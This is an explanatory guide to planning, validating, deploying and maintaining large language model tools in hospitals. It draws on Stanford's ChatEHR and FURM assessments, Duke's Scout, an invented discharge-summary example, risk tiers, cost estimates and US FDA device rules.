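# Bringing large language models into clinical use: planning, development, validation, deployment and maintenance

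## What clinical language models are and the stages of bringing one into use

A clinical language model is a large language model, and the software around it, that a hospital, clinic or health system uses to care for patients or document their care. These systems draft notes from recorded visits, summarise long records, answer clinicians' questions about a patient's history, draft replies to patients' messages and support clinical decisions. Most US hospitals now use generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) for at least one purpose. Bringing a clinical language model into use takes five stages: planning, development, validation, deployment and maintenance. The hospital or health system that deploys the model has a part in all five, even when one company trained the model and another sells the product.

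### How the model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developer sets those values by training the network on huge quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, estimates that 1,000 English words make about 1,300 tokens. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

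No step in that procedure compares a sentence with the facts. According to the same guide, a bare model has no built-in way to verify truth and no access to anything outside its training data. The patient's record therefore has to be supplied when the model is used, and the output has to be checked outside the model. Fluency is not a sign of accuracy, because the model produces false statements by the same calculation as true ones, and they read just as well.

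### What surrounds the model in a hospital

The prompt is the text given to the model, made up of an instruction and any material the instruction refers to. The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can take at one time. Patient data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and in which clinicians do much of their work.

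*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts fit together in ChatEHR, a system that Stanford Medicine built and opened to its doctors in September 2025. A clinician opens a tab in the patient's chart and chooses the types of data and the time range. The software collects the matching notes, results and orders, counts the tokens and selects a model. If the record is too long for the context window, the software splits it and processes the pieces in parallel. The longest records reach 20 million tokens. Most answers arrive within 20 seconds, but larger records can take up to 50 seconds, two-thirds of which is spent assembling the record.

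The software inserts a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before the clinician's question. Stanford's prompt instructs the model to answer only from the notes supplied for that patient and to indicate when information is missing. The team chose this wording from three candidates after a physician scored 150 answers. The model may still fail to follow the prompt. In 719 summaries from the first three months of general use, an automated check found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations (statements not in the record) and 1.60 were inaccuracies (statements the record contradicts). These figures are estimates because the check used a second language model.

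Retrieval is another way to get the record to the model. The software searches the record first and passes on only the passages that seem relevant. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which Duke University's health system uses to search records this way. Scout searches in several steps across notes, laboratory results, medications, pathology and imaging, and gives every claim a citation that opens the source when clicked. This makes answers quicker to check, but if the search misses a passage, the answer can't include it and the citations won't show that it is missing.

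The clinician who reads the output is the last part of the system. In its training video, Stanford stresses that users must verify an answer before basing a decision on it. Shah and colleagues warn that users may verify answers less often as they get used to the tool, which is a reason to track how often they open the source documents.

### The main uses and how common they are

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the latest national figures. It estimates that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, based on a survey of 2,203 hospitals conducted between April and October 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported 31.5% a year earlier, but counted only language models integrated with the electronic health record. On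 that narrower basis, the 2025 figure is 61%, close to double the previous year's.

Ambient documentation, or drafting notes from recorded visits, is the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hyperscribe, a product of the EHR company Canvas Medical, transcribes the audio, works out who is speaking, picks out what belongs in the chart and turns it into structured entries. Errors can enter at each step. One clinician reported a near-perfect history that attributed psychiatric problems to the patient when she had been talking about her father's.

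Other uses are less common. In the 2025 survey, 42% of hospitals generated messages for the patient portal (the website where patients write to their clinicians), 34% generated discharge summaries and 33% summarised charts for nursing handoffs. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, a systematic review, cites one study in which draft replies to patients lowered clinicians' task load and work exhaustion. The figure for clinical decision support was 54%, but that also includes older predictive software. The survey had no separate entry for answering questions about a patient's record, which is what Stanford and Duke built their systems to do.

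In these figures, a hospital counts as a user even if few of its staff use the tool. At Duke, 1,768 people began using Scout in the 29 days after the health system opened it to 8,306 accounts. At Stanford, 1,075 of the roughly 7,000 people with access had become users within three months. Research lags well behind adoption. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only nine concerned a system integrated into real clinical work.

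### Fixed tasks, open-ended use and the parties involved

In a fixed task, a preset prompt runs on preset data. Stanford had seven of these in routine use, including one that looks for surgical site infections and one that screens inpatients for transfer to a lower-acuity site, which saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day by hand. In open-ended use, clinicians can ask anything in a chat window. Shah and colleagues sorted the questions that Stanford's clinicians typed and found 849 clusters of medical tasks.

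How a hospital can test the system depends on whether it does a fixed task or offers open-ended chat. For a fixed task, the hospital can assemble a reference set, a collection of local cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and retest the system on it whenever something changes. No reference set covers everything users might ask in a chat window, so Stanford samples the chat logs and collects ratings, which only about 5% of users give.

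Scout falls somewhere in between. Users may ask any question, but each question concerns a single patient and is answered without reference to earlier ones. Over 11 months, Duke's users wrote 46,485 distinct prompts and saved 752 tasks for reuse. A prompt that many people reuse is close to a fixed task, and the hospital could test it as one.

Several organisations usually share responsibility for these systems. The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. A vendor, often the EHR supplier, builds a product around it. The deploying organisation buys that product or builds the surrounding software itself, as Stanford and Duke did. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, 61% from their EHR developer and 29% from their own staff, and many had tools from more than one of these sources. Richwine and colleagues think the "self-developed"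 tools are mostly adapted commercial models. Two-thirds of the hospitals that used AI for discharge summaries relied on their EHR developer alone.

A hospital can also run the model on its own computers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a European hospital that did so to comply with the EU's data protection law. The hospital started with 28 physicians and later had 1,028 users. Running the model locally also lets the hospital decide when the model changes, which most buyers can't do.

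### The difference from older predictive models

Hospitals already had experience with another kind of AI, the predictive model, which takes a set list of measurements and returns a probability, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. Developers train each model for one task on records from a defined population. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that such a model inevitably becomes less accurate, because patients and their outcomes come to differ from those in the training data. Hospitals therefore learned to monitor each model for this expected loss of accuracy.

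A general language model was not trained to write summaries at a particular hospital, so it has no local training population to drift away from. According to Kellogg and colleagues, its performance varies with prompts, the setting, advances in medical knowledge and how people work with it, and may differ between groups of patients in ways that are hard to predict. The vendor may also update the model without the hospital knowing. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring each shared capability, such as summarisation, across all the tasks that depend on it.

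Hyperscribe's test results give a sense of how much the underlying model matters. Canvas Medical compared seven versions on 823 cases, scoring them with rubrics (written lists of criteria). The first four versions differed in prompts and structure, but all had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer models from outside developers and reached 94.7%. This is a vendor's study of its own product. Another update could presumably lower the scores, and a hospital that had tested only the fourth version would have known little about how well the fifth performed.

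The older kind of drift also still occurs. Stanford periodically re-extracts its test patients' records, partly to catch changes in how staff document care. If a hospital redesigns its note templates, a preset prompt may no longer retrieve the necessary information, even though the model hasn't changed.

### An invented example: the discharge-summary tool

A hypothetical 400-bed hospital wants a tool to draft discharge summaries, which tell the clinicians who take over a patient's care what happened in hospital and what should follow. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, these are hard to write because one clinician often has to summarise care given by a whole team, using information scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written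 discharge summaries* notes that late or inadequate summaries increase the risk of medication errors and preventable readmissions.

In the invented hospital, a doctor preparing a discharge presses a button in the EHR. The software gathers the notes, results and medication orders from that admission and sends them with a preset prompt to an outside developer's language model. A draft discharge summary appears in the EHR, and the doctor edits and signs it before it leaves the hospital. Drafting the summary is a fixed task. The hospital has not yet decided whether to buy the tool from its EHR vendor or build it in-house.

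Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a real version of this example. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts by secure email every morning. In feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The physicians believed they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the EHR's time logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. Their burnout scores still fell, perhaps because correcting a draft feels easier than writing one from scratch.

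### The five stages

Each stage ends at a gate, a decision point where the team must show specified evidence before the system moves on. Published frameworks divide much the same work into different stages.

During planning, the organisation decides whether to go ahead at all. The team chooses the task, judges the risk and sets measures of success, which the National Academy of Medicine's *Health and Health Care AI Lifecycle* (2025) extends beyond statistical accuracy to clinical and economic outcomes. The team also has to check whether the records contain the information the system needs. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, ask this of any project that extracts information from clinical text. Their scope excludes text generation, but the question applies there too. If doctors at the invented hospital seldom write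 down why they stopped a drug, no model can report the reason, but a fluent draft may give one anyway.

In development, the team builds or buys the system, adapts it to local records, and checks whether it does the chosen task well enough to justify a formal test. First attempts vary a good deal. In two early Stanford pilots, clinicians found two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, but only one-eighth of the draft shift summaries for nurses. After the second result, the team revisited the prompt and the choice of data.

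Validation must establish whether the system works on the organisation's own patients and whether clinicians catch its errors. To avoid any risk to patients, it starts with past cases or with silent running, in which the system processes live data but its outputs are hidden from the people giving care. Pilots and trials with clinicians follow. Published benchmark results are a weak substitute for this testing because, as Patterson and colleagues warn, they rarely predict a language model's accuracy on a specific clinical task. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, written for public health projects, places the decision to go ahead between testing and first use.

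At each step of deployment, as more people get access, the organisation has to ask whether they can use the system safely and keep working if it fails. Duke first gave Scout to 213 people who had worked with its innovation institute before, then to specialty groups, and only in July 2026, after a security review, to the whole health system. New users had to complete a course of about 11 minutes. A small first group of enthusiasts is an easy test, and their success is weak evidence that a tired resident new to the tool could use it well.

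Maintenance lasts as long as the system is in use. During this stage, the organisation checks whether the system still performs as it did when it was approved and whether it is still worth having. Stanford reruns the reference set for each fixed task when a developer updates or withdraws the model behind it. Maintenance also includes retiring systems. Stanford switched off its discharge-summary tool in April 2026, ahead of a similar one from its EHR supplier, although physicians had kept using it for six months after the pilot.

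The stages form a loop. A new model version sends the system back to validation, and a new use sends it back to planning. Smaller changes can also return it to an earlier stage. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the option to search a patient's entire record in Scout with a two-year window. Searches of the entire record had a median cost of $1.51, against $0.13 for a 30-day window. After the change, the model can no longer receive older history, so an earlier test on whole records no longer describes the system clinicians use.

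## Planning: choosing the task, the risk level and the measures of success

Planning ends with a decision to go ahead, change the proposal or drop it. It costs little compared with the later stages. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single AI model into a hospital's workflow. The paper describes the FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment, which Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, requires for proposed AI tools.

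### The problem and the present workflow

Proposals often specify a product from the start. In *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), Stanford Health Care's chief executive, David Entwistle, recommends starting with what the organisation needs to improve. A request for "an AI tool for discharge summaries" leaves out what is wrong with the summaries. Suppose a third of a hospital's summaries reach the patient's family doctor more than two days after discharge. A drafting tool might help if doctors write them late because they lack time, but it won't help if finished summaries are waiting for a senior doctor's signature.

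The team therefore follows a sample of discharges from start to finish before choosing a remedy. In a FURM assessment, assessors diagram the workflow and mark each point where the model's output would lead someone to act. Stanford's data scientists also shadow employees, because people who know a problem well may not know whether AI could help.

The hospital should measure how long doctors spend on each summary from the EHR's logs rather than from doctors' estimates, since physicians in Stanford's discharge-summary pilot overestimated the time they saved. It also needs an error count for summaries that doctors wrote unaided, so that it can compare the drafts' error rate with theirs. It can't collect that count once most doctors start from a draft.

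The baseline should also include staff capacity. Stanford's APLUS simulation combines a model's accuracy with the number of cases staff can handle. If a tool flags 40 patients a day and the case manager has time for 10, the other 30 flags bring no benefit. The assessors choose a unit of benefit that suits the task, which for a tool meant to reduce readmissions might be the days a patient spends in hospital in the six months after discharge.

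### Remedies that need no language model

The first part of a FURM assessment also covers existing alternatives, and the financial projection compares the tool with the status quo. One reason to insist on these comparisons, according to Michelle Mello, a law and health policy professor who co-directs Stanford's ethics lab for healthcare AI, is that it is easy for clinicians and managers to "fall in love with technological solutions" (Stanford Health Policy, *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*).

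The hypothetical hospital has several cheaper options. Doctors could write the summary bit by bit during the stay, or the hospital could stop requiring the second signature for simple cases. Ordinary software could copy the discharge medications and latest results into a template. Such software can't invent a drug, so it is worth using even if the hospital later uses a language model. The model would then write only the account of what happened and why.

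### Intended use, excluded uses and the owner

An intended-use statement specifies the tool's users, patients, input data and output, and what happens to the output before it affects care. For the discharge tool, it could read: "Doctors on adult medical and surgical wards use the tool to draft a discharge summary from the notes, results and medication orders of the current admission. The discharging doctor edits and signs every draft."

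The plan should define excluded uses just as precisely. The invented hospital rules out children's, maternity and psychiatric wards, where it has no plans to test the tool. It also rules out sending drafts straight to patients, using them to choose billing codes and asking the model for treatment advice. The software can enforce some of these limits, for example by hiding the button in children's charts. Others depend on staff training, and the plan should record how each limit is enforced.

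The intended use of a chat window is hard to describe. Developers conventionally state the intended use first and then work through the risks. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, which examines how developers of medical language models manage risk under EU device law, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose starting with possible uses and their risks, and using these to define the intended use. A hospital can borrow the method if it knows what staff are likely to ask. Before it built ChatEHR, Stanford learned this about its own staff from SecureGPT, a secure web application it launched in January 2024. The wording of the intended use also affects whether the tool counts as a medical device.

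The plan then names the people responsible. Stanford appoints a representative of the clinical service to champion the tool, a budget owner, and an application owner who looks after the computing. Ideally, the clinical representative and the budget owner join during the initial assessment. When three people share responsibility, each may expect another to act if something goes wrong. The invented hospital makes its head of general medicine accountable for the discharge tool and lets that person suspend it without waiting for a committee.

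### Risk tiers

A risk tier determines how much testing and supervision a use requires. *Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad et al., 2026), a comment article, proposes four tiers based on the harm an error could do, without calculating probabilities. Clinicians would adopt the scheme themselves while regulation catches up.

| Tier | What puts a use here | Examples | Controls |
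|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Errors are unlikely to harm patients | Scheduling, billing queries, general information about a condition | Local procedures, approved prompts, human sign-off before anything leaves the organisation |
| Moderate | The output informs clinical work but does not directly determine treatment | Record summaries for clinicians, draft notes and referrals, drug information, matching patients to trials | A clinician confirms each output before it enters care; staff training; audit logs; periodic quality review |
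| High | The output directly influences important clinical decisions | Discharge summaries, treatment recommendations, telehealth triage, automated replies about care plans | Formal clinical validation, clear limits on use, multidisciplinary approval, continuous monitoring, control of model changes, regulatory assessment where it applies |
| Critical | Mostly systems that act without a clinician or draw on many patients' data | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing, unsupervised mental health chatbots, training on real patient data | No routine use without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent, real-time human override and independent safety monitoring |

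The discharge tool fits more than one row. It condenses a record and drafts a document, which are both moderate-risk activities, but Mohammad and colleagues list discharge summaries by name in the high tier, along with consent forms and patient instructions. The high tier seems right because the reader is often a doctor who never saw the patient in hospital and cannot tell if the summary fails to mention that a drug was stopped. The hospital therefore has to validate the tool formally and control every change of model, whereas in the moderate tier it could have relied mainly on the signing doctor's review.

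Other schemes would rate the same discharge tool differently. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review of AI in cancer case conferences, treats case summaries and document drafting as low-risk. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) uses a grid from an international group of device regulators. The grid assigns a category from I to IV, with IV the highest, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and whether the information informs clinical management, drives it, or serves to treat or diagnose. A summary that informs the care of someone with a serious condition falls into category I, and one for a critical condition into category II. The tool can therefore be rated anywhere from the bottom tier to the second highest, depending on the scheme. A tier label is of little use unless the plan also names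 the scheme and explains the rating.

Stanford is considering a tool to screen inpatients for transfer to its community hospital, which could fit several of Mohammad and colleagues' risk tiers. Freeing beds is workflow optimisation, which they consider low risk. Checking patients against criteria resembles trial matching, a moderate-risk use, while deciding who can safely leave a specialist hospital looks more like risk stratification, which is high risk. Even the critical tier could apply if read literally, because it includes "data synthesis across patient records".

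Asking what would follow a wrong output, and who would notice, helps set the risk tier. A patient wrongly flagged by the tool could be transferred to a hospital less able to treat a complication, but a clinician who reads the chart before each transfer can prevent that. A patient the tool misses stays put, which keeps a bed occupied but carries little risk of harm. The moderate tier is therefore defensible if a clinician reviews every flagged patient. The tool would belong in the high tier if the list triggered transfers automatically, or if reviewers began approving names without opening the charts.

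The risk tier also affects who should be accountable for the tool. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* extends accountability from the individual clinician to the department and then to the whole institution as risk increases. Transfers between hospitals involve several departments, so no single clinician could be accountable for the screening tool, whatever its tier.

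### Stanford's intake process and ethics review

A FURM assessment begins with a meeting between Stanford's data science team and the people making the request, who may be clinicians, researchers or a vendor. The first stage, "what and why", examines the problem, the tool's usefulness in simulation, the finances and the ethics. The second covers the technical and organisational work of deploying the tool, and the third covers evaluation and monitoring. Each stage produces a report with a recommendation, and a committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to review the first-stage reports. When Callahan and colleagues wrote, the team could complete one assessment a month and hoped to deploy three to five projects a year.

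Two of the first six proposals went ahead. One screens for arterial disease in the legs and would affect about 1,400 patients a year, and the other improves documentation and billing codes for about 35,000. Two others were rejected for reasons other than the model's accuracy. A screen for a type of heart attack would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost, and a tool to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients needed full-time nurses to contact about 700 people.

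Callahan and colleagues developed the process mainly for predictive models. When Stanford wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, they assessed only the ethics because they judged the usefulness and financial estimates unnecessary. This let the pilot start sooner, but left no forecast to compare the results with. Stanford's finance team has since built an estimating tool for its language-model projects.

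The Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) conducts the ethics review. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, a small team aims to finish within 30 days. It interviews eight to ten people, drawn from those proposing the tool, its users and patients, and looks for conflicts between their values or expectations. The questions cover responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoidance of harm, and patients' autonomy. For the documentation tool, the review raised the possibility that better coding would lead to larger bills for patients, which no accuracy test would have revealed. A panel of ethics experts checks the draft report, and the committee of leaders makes the decision. HEAL-AI notes that its reports sometimes help the organisation refuse a proposal because the risks outweigh the benefits or the benefits are too small. Smaller hospitals can start from the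 templates and sample reports in HEAL-AI's *Resources*, which include a review of a tool that drafts notes from recorded visits.

### Patients, front-line staff and data protection

Stanford also consults a standing group of patients. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes 10 paid volunteers who joined in fall 2024 and were trained in the basics of AI; Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) gives the number as 14. Before a focus group, members receive a plain-English account of the tool, how well it performs and why its proposers want it. They discuss what could go wrong and later comment on the draft report. They have commented on alert fatigue (staff ignoring warnings because there are so many), missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. After a year, Mello and her co-authors concluded that patients gave useful advice without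 slowing the assessments down. The co-authors include two panel members and the lab's other director, so this conclusion is not independent of the programme.

Front-line staff know where the official workflow differs from the real one. While developing ChatEHR, Stanford held 15 interviews with clinicians and administrative staff and surveyed 40 nurses. The invented hospital should talk to its ward pharmacists, who check medication lists at discharge, and to the family doctors who receive the summaries. Staff also have an interest in what happens to any time the tool saves, and Shah and colleagues recommend deciding this jointly with them.

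The hospital has to settle data protection before it first tests the model on real records. The plan lists which data leave the EHR, where they go, who can read them, how long they are kept and whether the model's developer may train on them. It has to include prompts, outputs and logs, since a saved question about a patient is also patient data. In the United States, federal health privacy law requires a vendor that handles identifiable records for a hospital to sign a business associate agreement. A narrow intended use also limits the data the hospital needs to share. The discharge tool needs only the current admission, so the hospital has no reason to send the outside developer ten years of psychiatric notes.

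Staff may already be using public chatbots. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, recalls in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that when ChatGPT appeared, the hospital didn't know whether people would enter protected health information. The hospital built SecureGPT to give them a safe place to experiment. Planners also have to decide what to tell patients. Shah and colleagues warn that using AI to save time may conflict with patients' expectation that a person has checked the result, and they favour specific notices when AI influences a care decision.

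### What saved time is worth

Stanford's finance team sorts the expected benefits of each fixed task into three classes. Cost savings are direct reductions in spending, time savings are staff hours freed, and revenue growth is new income, for instance from treating more patients in the same beds. The team makes a cautious projection for the first year and a steady-state projection that approximates the third year.

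The proposed transfer-screening tool is estimated to be worth $2.3 million to $3.2 million a year. Labour savings make up about $75,000 of that, or roughly 3%. Nearly all the rest depends on gaining five inpatient beds a day and filling them with new patients. Five beds a day comes to 1,825 bed days a year, but the reported figure is 5,220 to 7,330. The two would agree if each of five daily transfers freed a bed for three or four days, but Shah and colleagues don't spell this out. At the same value per bed day, 1,825 bed days would bring in only about $800,000. This was an early projection for a tool not yet in use, and a reviewer should resolve the discrepancy before approving the tool.

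A similar tool already in use, which screens patients for transfer to a lower-acuity site, saves case managers about four hours of chart review a day, but this may not reduce the hospital's costs. Shah and colleagues found that the saved hours don't translate directly into more work done, because they often come in fragments too short for another task. The hospital also pays the same salaries unless it cuts posts, hires fewer people or reduces overtime. They estimated the labour savings at about $100,000 a year and the added revenue, from 1,700 transfers, at $2.4 million or more. Another tool, which identifies patients for hospice care, saves an estimated 6,570 hours a year, equal to three full-time jobs. Stanford struggled to estimate the financial value of its impact, partly because it has no dedicated hospice unit.

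The savings estimate for ChatEHR's chat window is weaker still. Shah and colleagues multiply 100 daily users by three queries each, ten minutes saved per query and $120 an hour, which gives about $2.2 million a year. But they assumed the ten minutes, and if the true figure were three, the savings would be about $660,000 a year.

The same assumption about time saved could decide the invented hospital's case. With 20,000 discharges a year and the same hourly rate, saving ten minutes per summary would be worth $400,000 a year, and saving three minutes would be worth $120,000. The tool would therefore recover its $200,000 integration cost within a year at ten minutes per summary, but not at three. Both sums are the estimated value of staff time, not cash savings.

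A hospital may still have good reasons to buy it. Sharp distinguishes hard value from soft value. For Stanford, hard value includes shorter stays and fewer readmissions as well as money. Stanford uses AI scribes for their soft value, because they improve visits for doctors and patients, and does not expect to see more people as a result. If the invented hospital wants the discharge tool mainly to reduce burnout, it should record that goal and measure burnout.

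### Success measures, stopping thresholds and the budget

Each expected benefit and likely harm needs a measure. For the discharge tool, the hospital could use EHR logs to track the minutes spent on each summary, and could also track the share of summaries sent within two days and the omissions and unsupported claims in a monthly sample. The right target depends on the task. Stanford designed its surgical-infection screen to flag too many patients rather than miss one, so its target is for reviewers to confirm an infection in only 10% of flagged patients.

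A stopping threshold is a result that the organisation agrees in advance will end or suspend the project. FURM monitoring plans may include minimum levels of performance that trigger retraining, along with arrangements for retiring the model, but Callahan and colleagues give no numbers. The invented hospital chooses its own:

- The tool does not go to a pilot if its drafts contain more serious errors than doctors' unaided summaries of the same cases.
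- The owner suspends it if an error from a draft reaches a signed summary and seriously harms a patient.
- The hospital withdraws it after six months if the logs show less than two minutes saved per summary and late summaries have not fallen by a quarter.

The hospital sets these figures before it has any results, because once it has paid for the tool and trained its staff, the people who championed it will be inclined to excuse a poor outcome. Sharp lists ending unsuccessful uses quickly as one of the main challenges of AI.

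The sample must be large enough to show whether the threshold has been met. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error, a test of 50 drafts has about a 60% chance of finding none, while a test of 300 has about a 5% chance.

Running the model may be the smallest item in the budget. ChatEHR's chat window costs Stanford about $1,500 a month in model fees. If two doctors each score 30 discharge summaries a month to check the output, at 15 minutes apiece, they spend 180 hours a year, worth $21,600 at $120 an hour. The hospital also needs money to retest the tool when the model changes and to retire it, which includes ending the contract, preserving the records and restoring the old way of working. Stanford's discharge tool ran for only six months after its pilot, so a plan that needs five years to recover its costs is risky.

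### The planning document

The planning document brings these findings together for the people who decide. For each entry, the team also writes down what would count against going ahead. At the invented hospital, it could look like this:

| Entry | Finding that would justify stopping |
|---|---|
| Problem and baseline | Summaries are late because they wait for a signature |
| Alternatives | A template with automatic medication lists fixes most of the delay |
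| Intended and excluded uses | The hospital cannot keep the tool out of wards where nobody has tested it |
| Accountable owner | No clinical leader will accept responsibility for it |
| Risk tier, with reasons | The tool belongs in the high tier and the hospital cannot afford formal validation |
| Data protection | The developer will not rule out training on patients' records |
| Views of patients and staff | Pharmacists expect to spend more time correcting drafts than doctors save |
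| Success measures and thresholds | The EHR logs cannot show how long a summary takes |
| Costs and benefits | The case depends on ten minutes saved, and similar tools save three |

Different people should assemble the evidence and judge it. The Coalition for Health AI assigns the first job to a "reporter" and the second to a "reviewer", who may be an executive of the organisation or independent of it. A reviewer who rejects a proposal should also state what would change the decision. For Stanford's tool for cancer patients, the nurses cost too much for the three types of cancer in the proposal, but Callahan and colleagues note that including patients with other cancers would alter the calculation.

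## When medical-device rules apply and what they require

The intended-use statement drafted during planning also determines whether US device law applies. AI counts as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces this law, does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product but not in another.

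The FDA judges a product's intended use from its labels, its advertising, the maker's statements and the circumstances of sale. If a vendor's brochure promises that a tool "picks the right antibiotic", a line in the manual calling it a documentation aid will have little effect on that judgment. But a product does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that clinicians use it in other ways. This matters for chat windows, where some users will ask for treatment advice even if their training tells them not to.

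### The software that Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative support. Another covers electronic patient records, on condition that the software is not meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A separate exclusion covers decision support, and software has to meet all four of its criteria:

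1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

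A chatbot that advises patients about their doses fails the third criterion, because its user is not a health professional.

The FDA explains how it currently interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now chooses not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency can change this policy without a new law. Software for urgent decisions can still fall under device rules, because a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to review the reasons for an alert.

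### Three tools compared

| Tool | Likely position in the United States | Features that could make it a device |
|---|---|---|
| Note drafter | Outside device rules if it records what was said and done | Suggesting diagnoses that nobody raised; analysing the patient's voice for signs of disease |
| Record summariser | Usually outside if it condenses the record for a clinician and links to the sources | Calculating a risk of deterioration for an urgent decision; interpreting scans or heart tracings |
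| Treatment adviser | Outside only if it meets all four criteria or the FDA uses enforcement discretion | Advising patients directly; giving recommendations whose basis the doctor cannot check |

These are applications of the criteria, not FDA rulings. A hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing how it classifies the product and why, and the vendor can ask the FDA for its view.

The note drafter is the easiest case, but it can still cause harm. The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of equipment that summarises a consultation and inadvertently generates a diagnosis that was never discussed. Classification depends on what a product is for, so this error does not make the drafter a medical device, and being outside the device rules is not evidence that a product is safe.

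The exclusion for patient records may not cover a record summariser, since choosing what to include is arguably a form of analysis. The decision-support exclusion allows analysis, but the clinician must be able to review its basis. Citations like those in Duke's Scout help clinicians do this, except for anything the summary leaves out. There is a reasonable case that the invented hospital's discharge tool falls outside device rules as long as it reports decisions doctors have already made. If the vendor adds a box of suggested follow-up tests, the hospital has to apply the four criteria to that function separately.

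A tool that reads a patient's notes and recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia could meet the criteria if it showed the doctor the guideline passage, allergy entry and kidney results behind the recommendation. Giving only a drug name and a fluent justification would make a much weaker case, because the model also generates the justification, which may not reflect what produced the recommendation. If the tool also interpreted the chest X-ray, it would fail the first criterion, however good its explanations were.

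The FDA has never reviewed most of the large language model products that hospitals are buying. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that none was enabled by generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, said most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to functions such as administration.

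### The 2025 draft on the device lifecycle

US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The class largely determines what the manufacturer must show before selling the device. For many Class II devices, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while most Class III devices need FDA premarket approval.

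In January 2025 the FDA published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit for devices that contain AI. It covers:

- the device, its users and its place in the workflow
- the user interface and labelling, including known limitations
- risks, including those from users misunderstanding an output
- the origin of the training and test data, and how well they represent the intended patients
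- the model's design and development
- validation, with results for relevant patient groups
- plans for monitoring performance, and cybersecurity

A hospital can use the same list to question a vendor, even about a tool that device rules don't cover. The draft is weaker on what happens after sale. In comments reported by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), one group complained that the FDA encouraged monitoring without requiring it and did not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. The American Medical Association was largely positive and urged the FDA to finalise the guidance. Anyone citing the 2025 text in a contract should first check whether a final version has replaced it. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers as a regulation does.

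### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. The agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The August 2025 version of the final guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts.

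The description of modifications lists each planned change, whether it will apply to every site or only some, and whether the software will make it automatically. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. A change described as "improve the model as technology advances" is too vague to test.

The modification protocol describes how to make and check each change. It covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update and telling users.

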